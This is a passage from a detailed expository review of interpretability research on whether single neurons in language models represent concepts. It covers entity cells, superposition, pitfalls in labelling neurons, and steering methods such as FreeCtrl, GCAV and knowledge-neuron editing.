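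The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is large, but it depends on favourable conditions. The entities were popular, their cells had already passed one causal test, and the model could already answer the questions. The average vector also represents X as an entity to the later layers, so the cell only has to indicate which one. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the cell's normal departure from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this may make the result too optimistic and suggest repeating the test with one fixed strength.

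The results were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, entities recovered by activation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, gave weaker results than Qwen2.5-7B. Its candidate for Obama is a different cell, (0, 2883). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions, kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. That further training is short compared with a model's original training. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that during original training, the neurons that carry a behaviour can keep changing after the behaviour has settled.

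### Are these grandmother cells?

Yona and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person, such as your grandmother. The idea has been controversial in neuroscience too. They cite a 2008 paper by Quian Quiroga and other neuroscientists, whose title describes the coding of concepts in one brain region as sparse but not "grandmother-cell" coding. In a sparse code, a few cells respond to each person, but each cell may respond to several people.

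The best argument for the comparison is that the cells respond to the entity rather than to one spelling of its name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form shared a cell, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts.

Some cells are clearly not specific to one entity. In the full list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share cell (2, 10473). Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, and the city of Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method records activations at the last token of the name, so these cells may respond to that word or to the place it names. The suppression test passed for the city of Troy but failed for Helen, as one would expect if the cell represents the city.

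There also aren't enough neurons for every entity to have its own, since layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people and places with a Wikipedia article. Either less popular entities share neurons or the model identifies them in another way. Yona and colleagues say that single-neuron effects are common but not universal, and that the clearest cases are popular entities.

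Single-neuron results also warrant some caution. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, note that replications found many published recipes for steering with one neuron to be fragile or nonspecific. Using another entity's cell as a control is a good safeguard against nonspecific effects, at least for the entities tested.

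### Why might a name be more localised than politics?

Yona and colleagues chose to take the top neuron for each entity, and Zhang and colleagues chose to take the top 5% for each topic, so these sizes don't show that Obama takes up one neuron and political stance 5% of the network. Only the interventions are evidence of how localised a concept is, and the two teams used different ones. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

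One possible reason is that a name occupies a few neighbouring tokens, so the model can identify the person once the early layers have combined "Barack" and "Obama". A stance usually emerges from many small cues in the choice of words and arguments across a whole passage, and the model has to combine these first. Tam's probes fit this account, since they were close to chance in the earliest layers and improved steadily up to layer 14.

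Something similar seems to hold for topics. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for different subjects in several layers of a model. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons. The sets differed most in layer 25 and were more alike again in layer 35.

Still, a model doesn't always need many layers to summarise a passage. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely over the text. Their combined output is roughly a weighted sum over the surrounding words, and Gibson found hundreds of neurons in the same layer that respond to it. Since neurons for broad context can exist this early, being in layer 0 doesn't rule out FreeCtrl's entry for "republic".

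A second reason could be that confusing two people causes more errors than confusing two political topics. A model can't work out Obama's birthplace or his wife's name from what it knows about other presidents, so if it used the same neurons for Obama and Clinton, it would often give the wrong answer. Opinions on crime and immigration, by contrast, tend to go together in the training data, so a model that used the same neurons for both would usually be right. Training would then be more likely to separate names than political topics. The large overlap between Zhang and colleagues' six sets would fit this explanation, unless it is just an effect of large coefficients.

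A single neuron can also have a large effect on things other than names. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 23 that is active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most examples, changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to help with getting from a state to its capital, a step that applies to many places, and doesn't stand for a place itself. It may resemble an entity cell in having a narrow job whose result shows up in a single word.

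The tests are easier to pass for names than for political stance. The entity test uses factual questions with short answers, and only requires the answer's first token to be among the top five. Tests of political stance judge a whole paragraph, so changing one word has little effect on the result. A fairer comparison would use the same model, score and kind of intervention for both. Qwen2.5-7B would be a natural choice, since both teams have studied it. One could compute stability scores for "Barack Obama" and for "the election", then activate the top neuron for each and count how many related words become more likely.

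## Is a unit that looks specific really specific?

A neuron can separate sports texts from other texts and still respond to many things besides sports. According to Barez and colleagues, calling a neuron the "blue" neuron would be justified if its coefficient were large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the coefficient moved the output towards or away from blue things. The close-to-zero condition is the hardest to check because it applies to all other text. Entity cells are the strongest evidence that some neurons come close to this standard, since suppressing the Obama cell left the model's recall of facts about Trump almost intact.

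### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Text involves far more concepts than a layer has neurons. If every concept needed its own neuron, a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent only 4,096 concepts. A model can represent more by giving each concept a direction (a combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

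*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours and two neurons. The same arrangement works for three topics. Politics gets the direction (1, 0), sports gets (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking gets (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions point to the corners of a triangle. These are values before the activation function, so they can be negative. To read off a topic, we take the dot product of the two neurons' values with the topic's direction and replace negative results with zero.

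| Topics in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Politics reading | Sports reading | Cooking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Politics and sports | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one or two topics are active, the readings identify the right ones, although two topics weaken each other's readings. When all three are active, the readings cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for text because a sentence involves a small fraction of the concepts a model represents. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, the number of concepts that can safely be active together grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of neurons.

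Neuron 1 looks like a politics neuron because political text gives it its highest value, but setting it to zero on sports text lowers the sports reading from 1 to 0.75. Neuron 2 looks like a sports neuron, but without it the readings for sports and cooking are always equal. A researcher who looked only at the texts that give each neuron its highest values would miss both effects.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this result carries over to real networks. But the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favours lining up concepts with individual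 neurons. The theory therefore allows for both specific and mixed neurons, and only measurements can show how common each kind is.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated in *NeuronScope* how many distinct meanings a neuron responds to. A language model described the texts that most strongly activated each neuron and split the description into separate conditions, which a clustering program grouped by meaning. The average was 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on how finely the program divides meanings, since "football" and "tennis" could be two groups or one. They also leave out weaker activations, which would probably add more groups.

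### How many good neurons does chance produce?

A search through all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium will find some that look specific by chance. Suppose we test them on 16 sentences, eight of them about sports. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight sentences rank highest, so a neuron that ranks them at random has a 1 in 12,870 chance of putting all the sports sentences on top. We would therefore expect seven or eight neurons to have perfect average precision but no connection to sports.

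The searches by Suau and colleagues used hundreds of sentences, which makes a perfect score by luck practically impossible. Luck still inflates the best scores, because a search favours neurons that happened to do well on the sentences it used. Testing the chosen neurons on new sentences removes this bias.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, Google's language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Some of the model's activations still correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% significance threshold.

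The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for the neurons of GPT-2 medium gives about one in two million. This would remove the correlations in the random BERT, but it doesn't solve a second problem. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a simple classifier can detect sentiment from its activations. In the trained BERT, sentiment classifiers did better than guessing in every layer, but in no layer did they differ significantly from classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies. The test computes

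p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. With 100 of them, p can't fall below about 0.01. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, only that much of what the classifiers found was already in the words.

A neuron search could use the same test by comparing the best neuron in the trained model with the best neuron in each random copy. Every search would then have the same number of chances to find a good match by luck. A neuron that merely responds to the token "election" might well appear in the random copies too.

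### The strongest examples depend on the dataset

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer and found that each dataset suggested a clear but different label. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or case.

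Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, but in only 14% of the sets picked at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Part of the explanation is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of sentences, which BERT represents in its own region of the space. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The researchers checked how word frequencies changed with neuron activation. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still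 far more than chance would produce, so some relations are stable across datasets.

These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons of a feed-forward layer. There is no particular reason to expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well. Feed-forward neurons may be more consistent across datasets, but the result is a good reason to test them on more than one.

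*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons promoting one specific next token are less exposed to the illusion, because they should promote that token in any context. It also draws each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The argument about next tokens partly applies to FreeCtrl's list, because Feng and colleagues selected value vectors by their output.

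### Does an explanation hold beyond its best examples?

A label that fits every top example may still be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper treats each label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

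| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top examples measures only recall, so for a unit that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores got worse when they randomly removed correct labels or added wrong ones. Only five, including overlap and correlation, reliably got worse in both cases.

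One of the scores that failed was the difference between average activations, which many neuron searches use. For example, a neuron that responds to all sports has a high average on football texts and a low average on a comparison set of mostly unrelated texts. The difference makes it look like a football neuron, even if the comparison set includes a few tennis texts, because they barely raise the average.

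*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested existing descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. An OpenAI team had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons and to score each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each, they generated sentences with words that fitted the description, and collected other sentences that activated the neuron.

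Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that should have activated them, and half of their activations were on words the descriptions didn't cover. For example, a neuron described as responding to colours was not active on "magenta" in one sentence, but was active in a sentence about somebody opening a bakery. The descriptions did capture something about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave a combined score of zero. But the original scores, all at least 0.8, didn't show which of the 300 descriptions were better.

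Those scores came from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is only 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

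Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output as their descriptions suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of supposed year neurons with those from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones, while neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept did much better. The descriptions were therefore a bigger problem than the neurons. Still, the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough, although later work found that it was enough for a task about state capitals.

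### An audit of 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examines how much such findings depend on the method. It covers 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

They measured how selective single neurons are with d′ ("d prime"). They don't define it, but the usual formula is

d′ = (mean on concept text − mean on other text) / standard deviation within each group

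A neuron with a mean activation of 5 on text about Paris, a mean of 2 on other text and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a d′ of 2. If both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 16% of texts at a d′ of 2 and about 0.1% at a d′ of 6.

In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data that Wu and colleagues used to select the neurons but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, it fell below the baseline for pseudo-concepts, which are presumably arbitrary groupings of text with no shared concept. A d′ of 2 is still a substantial difference, but it isn't what one would expect from a neuron that is inactive on all other text. Wu and colleagues built each concept direction from only about three to eight sentences. If they used similarly few to search for neurons, such a large drop is unsurprising.

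Holding the most selective neuron at a fixed value (clamping) made the text worse without bringing in the concept. Adding a direction computed from the whole residual stream did steer the model. With a Paris direction, for example, Llama-3.1-8B continued a story about a woman at her window by giving her a view of the Eiffel Tower. The paper gives no success rate for clamping, so the clamping result is weaker evidence than the result for d′.

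Wu and colleagues set stricter requirements for directions. For example, adding the Paris direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, adding the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. In five Qwen3 models, 71% to 100% of the 24 concepts passed. Larger models had seemed easier to steer at a fixed strength, but that strength changed the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. After the researchers adjusted for this and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, they found no significant trend with size.

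The choice of ranking method also affected the results for languages. Wu and colleagues removed neurons tied to Chinese or English and measured the damage to each language. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's predictions. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were on one language. This time, the effect was significant in seven models for each language. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, though Wu and colleagues call the change a reversal.

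In every model, a linear probe could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the residual stream, explaining 43% to 68% of the variation. Wu and colleagues compared this with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, which explained almost nothing. *Dead Salmons* reports a stricter comparison, in which Pythia-160m's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in place coordinates before any layer had processed them. Shuffled labels can rule out chance but can't show how much of a result comes from the words themselves.

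### Does the unit follow the word or its meaning?

Expressing the same meaning in a different form can help show whether a unit responds to the meaning or to a particular word. Wu and colleagues compared how neurons that were most active around a certain number responded to digits, such as "17", and to words, such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two sets of responses had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70. Random neurons had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so only part of the agreement is specific to number neurons. The correlation for number neurons was lower in most Qwen models, and close to zero in one.

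The opposite approach keeps the word and changes its role. Wilam does this by comparing real for loops with the bare word "for", and uses calibrated concept profiles to make the comparison a repeatable measurement for 188 Python elements in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model.

A program generates the prompts. It draws names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 Python files, and logs every choice. Set A contains the real construct. Set B contains the same token outside that role. Set C is ordinary code and shows how much each neuron normally varies. A neuron's entry in the profile is

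(mean on A − mean on B) / normal spread on C

If a neuron averages 4 on real loops and 2.5 on the bare word, and its normal spread is 0.5, its entry is (4 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 3. Wilam measures the spread separately for different kinds of position, because neurons behave differently on keywords than on names, for example.

To measure noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice, with the same basic code structures but different surroundings, and computes the distance between the two profiles:

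d = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

The median similarity was 0.986, a distance of about 0.17, where 0 means identical and 1.41 means unrelated. All other comparisons use this distance as their unit. It underestimates the total noise because both draws use the same structures, so Wilam also resamples the structures to get error margins.

Two further checks test whether the method produces a profile even when the sets being compared don't really differ. One shuffles the labels A and B, and the other splits a single set in half and compares the halves. In the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was at least six times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles from these checks. Repeatability alone would have been weaker evidence, because the prompts had so much in common that even an untrained network gave two profiles with a similarity of about 0.71.

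Wilam then took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for each construct. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 5%. The sets for "for" in loops and "for" in comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, overlapped by about 25%. OpenCoder also has separate tokens for an indented and an unindented "for", and the sets for loops starting with each overlapped by 49%, compared with about 84% when the measurement was repeated. So neither the token alone nor its role alone determines which neurons have the largest entries.

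Removing a construct's set also did more damage than removing random neurons for 14 of the 16 constructs where Wilam could test this. These neurons matter for their construct, but they are not necessarily exclusive to it. The for-loop neurons were concentrated among neurons that also belonged to many other constructs' sets. A profile can therefore pass every check against chance and still consist largely of shared neurons.

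The profiles also depend on the prompts. Changing the mix of names, lengths and surroundings moved the typical profile by more than twice the noise unit. For eight constructs, including the for loop, sets A and B also differed in the other code they contained, so part of the measured response is caused by that code. Wilam has tested only one model and one programming language.

### Testing a claim about (17, 1620)

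Anyone who claims that neuron (17, 1620) is specific to elections would first have to define the concept, for example as "text about political elections, in any wording", and then test the neuron on texts from several sources that were not used to find it.

Some of the texts should describe an election without using the word, as in "the country went to the polls". Others should use the word in another sense, as tax lawyers do when they call a choice an "election". A third group should cover neighbouring subjects, such as court rulings and parliamentary debates. A random sample of ordinary text, covering weak as well as strong activations, could reveal meanings nobody thought to test.

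The score should fall if the neuron misses election texts or is active on other texts. Scoring it on a second sample of texts would show how much the score varies. To find out how high a score can arise by chance, the researcher could repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and in randomised copies of GPT-2 medium, keeping the best neuron each time.

Showing that a neuron is specific to elections also requires intervening on it and making similar comparisons. Setting its coefficient to zero should harm predictions about elections more than predictions about parliament, and should harm election predictions more than removing other equally active neurons does. Raising the coefficient should promote election words more than other political words, and should promote them more than adding a random vector of the same length does.

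## Does changing a concept's units control what the model writes?

Geva and colleagues used value vectors to make GPT-2's output less toxic. They read through the vectors' top words and, in under five minutes, picked ten vectors that promote words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". They then set each vector's coefficient to 3, a fairly high value for GPT-2, and gave the model 1,225 openings that tend to lead to very toxic continuations. They scored the 20 tokens the model added to each opening with Google's Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity.

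They also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model chose among four equally likely tokens each time.

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
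|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten random vectors with harmless top words | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | not reported |

Self-debiasing identifies the words that a prompt for toxic text would make more likely, then lowers their probability. The ten hand-picked vectors did better than this method but raised perplexity more.

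The closest thing to a control was a set of ten random vectors. Their top words were rated harmless using Perspective, but nobody had checked whether the words were related to safety or politeness. The random vectors reduced toxicity by only about 6 points, compared with 28 for the hand-picked ones. The choice of vectors therefore seems to matter much more than the disturbance caused by adding any vectors, though only one random set was tested. Banning a list of words also reduced toxicity less than the hand-picked vectors did, so those vectors did more than keep out a few swear words.

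### FreeCtrl's control loop

Avoiding toxicity is probably easier than introducing a topic such as politics, because many more kinds of text are harmless than are political.

It is also hard to find a weight that works for every topic. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "This essay discusses" and tried several weights for the politics vectors. At a weight of 1, the model wrote about "sufficient evidence to support the conclusion". At 3, it wrote about political philosophy, and at 5 it kept repeating the word "state". With the sports vectors, however, it wrote a readable sentence about soccer at a weight of 5.

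FreeCtrl therefore adjusts the weight after every token. It first scores the text so far, including the opening. It measures each token's similarity to the closest keyword of the target attribute, using the model's token vectors, and averages these similarities over the text. It then divides this average by the text's average similarity to the other attributes. If a text has a similarity of 0.46 to sports and 0.40 to the other topics, its sports score is 0.46/0.40 = 1.15. FreeCtrl also scores the latest token alone in the same way and uses the higher of the two scores.

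For topics, the target is a score of 1.15. If the score s is at or above the target, the weight is zero and the model writes without steering. Otherwise, with L for the number of tokens so far,

weight = 1.5 / (1 + exp(−(1.15 − s) × L))

| Score so far | Weight at 4 tokens | Weight at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 1.10 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The formula acts partly like a switch, because the weight is at least 0.75 whenever the score is below the target. Feng and colleagues say that including the length makes weights higher at the start, before the text has a direction. The printed formula does the opposite, because the weight rises as the text gets longer if the score stays the same. The weight may still fall in practice, because the score should improve once topic words have appeared.

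A filter discards the finished text unless its final score is above the target. To control several attributes at once, FreeCtrl computes a weight for each and uses only the control center with the highest weight for the next token.

### How often is the text on topic?

For each topic, Feng and colleagues collected five continuations of each of 35 neutral openings. They used a classifier from earlier research to judge whether each text was on topic. PriorControl, the best of the trained methods they compared, learns from labelled examples of each attribute. Mix&Match uses existing classifiers to guide the text and needs no new training.

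| Method | Politics | Sports | Business | Technology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 74.9% | 46.5% | 62.4% | 98.6% | 70.6% |
| Mix&Match | 79.5% | 57.4% | 69.6% | 99.3% | 75.6% |
| PriorControl | 95.5% | 99.3% | 90.2% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| FreeCtrl | 93.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 96.5% |

With 700 topic texts per method, sampling error is more than a percentage point, so FreeCtrl and PriorControl are effectively tied. PriorControl was better on politics and sports, and FreeCtrl was better on business. FreeCtrl needs no training, so matching a trained method is a good result. Its text also had about half the perplexity, 27.2 against 54.3 across all the single-attribute tasks. When the methods controlled topic, sentiment and toxicity together, topic accuracy fell to 89.7% for FreeCtrl and 87.4% for PriorControl.

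Feng and colleagues then changed or removed one part of FreeCtrl at a time:

| Version | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.5% | 28.9 |
| Random scores instead of real ones | 88.0% | 31.1 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Fixed weight of 1.5 | 93.4% | 39.9 |
| No filter | 92.1% | 26.4 |

Most of the control comes from adding the vectors. Adding them with a fixed weight of 1.5 came within about 3 points of the full method, though the text was less fluent and more repetitive. The random scores used to switch the vectors on and off probably affected the filter too, because it uses the same score. If so, the fair comparison is with the version that has no filter, and monitoring adds only about 4 points over random switching.

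The 81.0% result at a weight of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the essay example, where a weight of 1 had no visible effect. Feng and colleagues may have used fewer vectors for the example, or that one sentence may not be typical.

They also tried FreeCtrl on LLaMA2-7B, a larger model from Meta:

| Topic | Unsteered | With FreeCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| Sports | 12.1% | 83.6% |
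| Business | 23.9% | 79.2% |
| Technology | 83.9% | 98.7% |

FreeCtrl clearly changes what this model writes about, although it is less accurate than on GPT-2 for every topic, by 12 to 17 points for all but technology. The scores without steering add up to 144.6%, so many texts must count towards more than one topic, and the classifier seems to label almost any text as technology. High technology scores are therefore weak evidence that a method works. PPLM, for example, scored 98.6% for technology on GPT-2 but only 46.5% for sports.

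### Are the selected vectors responsible?

Feng and colleagues don't report topic scores for unsteered GPT-2, for randomly chosen vectors or for the filter alone. A filter can greatly increase the share of on-topic texts without any steering. Suppose 120 of 1,000 unsteered texts are about sports, and the filter accepts 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. It keeps 96 sports texts and 44 others, so the share about sports rises from 12% to 69%, but it discards the other 860 texts. Feng and colleagues report an average of 9.8 seconds per accepted text, including the time spent on rejected ones, but not how many texts the filter rejected.

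Filtering can't explain most of FreeCtrl's success, because accuracy was still 92.1% without it. The lack of a test with random vectors is a more serious omission, though they would probably do badly, since there is no reason they should promote politics in particular. A harder test would replace the selected vectors with ones that rank a few hundred places lower for the same keywords. Feng and colleagues did vary the number of vectors per keyword from 10 to 50, and accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.5%. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that the exact list of positions matters little.

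Another useful comparison would raise the keywords' scores directly at the output without changing the network, using the same monitoring and filter. If this worked equally well, FreeCtrl's results would not be evidence that GPT-2 contains politics units. Dathathri and colleagues made a similar comparison for PPLM and found that changing the activations worked better than changing the output.

A classifier might also give a high score to a text just for containing the right words. FreeCtrl is especially prone to this problem because it selects its vectors by keyword, then uses similarity to keywords both to adjust their weight and to filter the results. One of its technology samples begins "In summary, power technology is now available to the military", which contains the keyword but reads oddly.

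Human ratings are somewhat reassuring. Three annotators gave FreeCtrl's texts 4.5 out of 5 for relevance to the attribute and 4.1 for quality, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for PriorControl. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hewitt and colleagues counted how many tokens in their steered texts came from the word list. The same count for FreeCtrl would help. A stricter test would be to delete the keywords from each text and check whether the classifier, or a reader, could still identify the topic.

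### Topic control with a direction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, steer with a direction in the residual stream and don't select neurons at all. (This is a different team from the one that studied political stance.) For a topic such as sports, they had GPT-4o write 100 prompts about sports and 100 about other things. They ran Llama-2-7b-chat on these prompts, recorded the output h of each layer and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's probability that h is about sports is

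P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The learned vector w, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction. Their method, GCAV, adds just enough of it to bring P up to a chosen level p₀. If P is already high enough, it adds nothing. Otherwise the strength is

ε = (s₀ − b − w·h) / ‖w‖

where s₀ = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −1 and the target is 95%, so that s₀ = 2.94. A text with h = (0, −1) has a P of 0.7% and needs a strength of 1.59. A text with h = (1, 0) is already at 88% and needs only 0.19.

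FreeCtrl and GCAV both adjust how strongly they steer the model depending on the text. FreeCtrl uses the words written so far, while GCAV uses the model's internal state and can therefore detect a topic before any keyword has appeared.

The evidence for GCAV's topic control consists mostly of sample answers. Asked to introduce a building, the model described a stadium under the sports direction, a children's museum under the child direction and film studios under the film direction. These answers brought in the topic and still answered the question. The topic fit more awkwardly when the model was asked how to make a bomb and refused to give instructions for bombs "or any other dangerous sports equipment".

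Zhang and colleagues tested three directions at once, increasing the strength for sports while keeping the strengths for formality and positive sentiment fixed. The texts became more relevant to sports, and the other two attributes stayed fairly stable. With ActAdd, an older method that adds directions at a fixed strength, relevance to sports barely changed but formality and sentiment varied a lot. Zhang and colleagues don't report a topic accuracy to compare with FreeCtrl's 96.5%.

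The sentiment results show how much the choice of openings matters. GCAV was tested on continuing 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone, and its better version succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for prompting the model to be positive. FreeCtrl's sentiment accuracy was 97.7%, but it started from neutral openings such as "In summary", which are easier to continue in either tone. Feng and colleagues didn't compare FreeCtrl with a plain instruction. That comparison would make little sense for GPT-2 medium, which isn't trained to follow instructions, but a plain instruction is the obvious alternative for newer models.

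### Knowledge neurons

FreeCtrl and GCAV are both based on the assumption that finding a concept in the network shows where to intervene. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on facts.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" in BERT. They hid the answer and measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the probability of the right word. To do this, they raised the neuron's coefficient from zero to its normal value m in 20 small steps and added up the effect on the probability P:

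contribution = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the coefficient, and α runs from 0 to 1. They repeated this for several phrasings of the same fact and kept the neurons found for most of them.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. For comparison, they also selected neurons only by how active they were, and those overlapped far more between facts.

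Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed the probability by less than 2%. A neuron can evidently be very active on a fact without strongly influencing the answer.

The 29% drop is weaker evidence than the increase after doubling, because Dai and colleagues selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals P(m) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron's coefficient goes to zero. The selection did not use coefficients above the normal value, so it does not explain the increase after doubling in the same way.

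### A shift in probability may not change the answer

A 29% drop can also leave the answer unchanged. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 60% to 43%, "Dublin" is probably still the most likely word. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested how often the preferred word changes. They used grammar, where right and wrong answers are easy to define. For example, the model should prefer "those" to "that" before "horses".

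The same search found one neuron in BERT for singular words like "this" and another, (9, 1094), for plural words like "these". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used. But suppressing the neurons found this way reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

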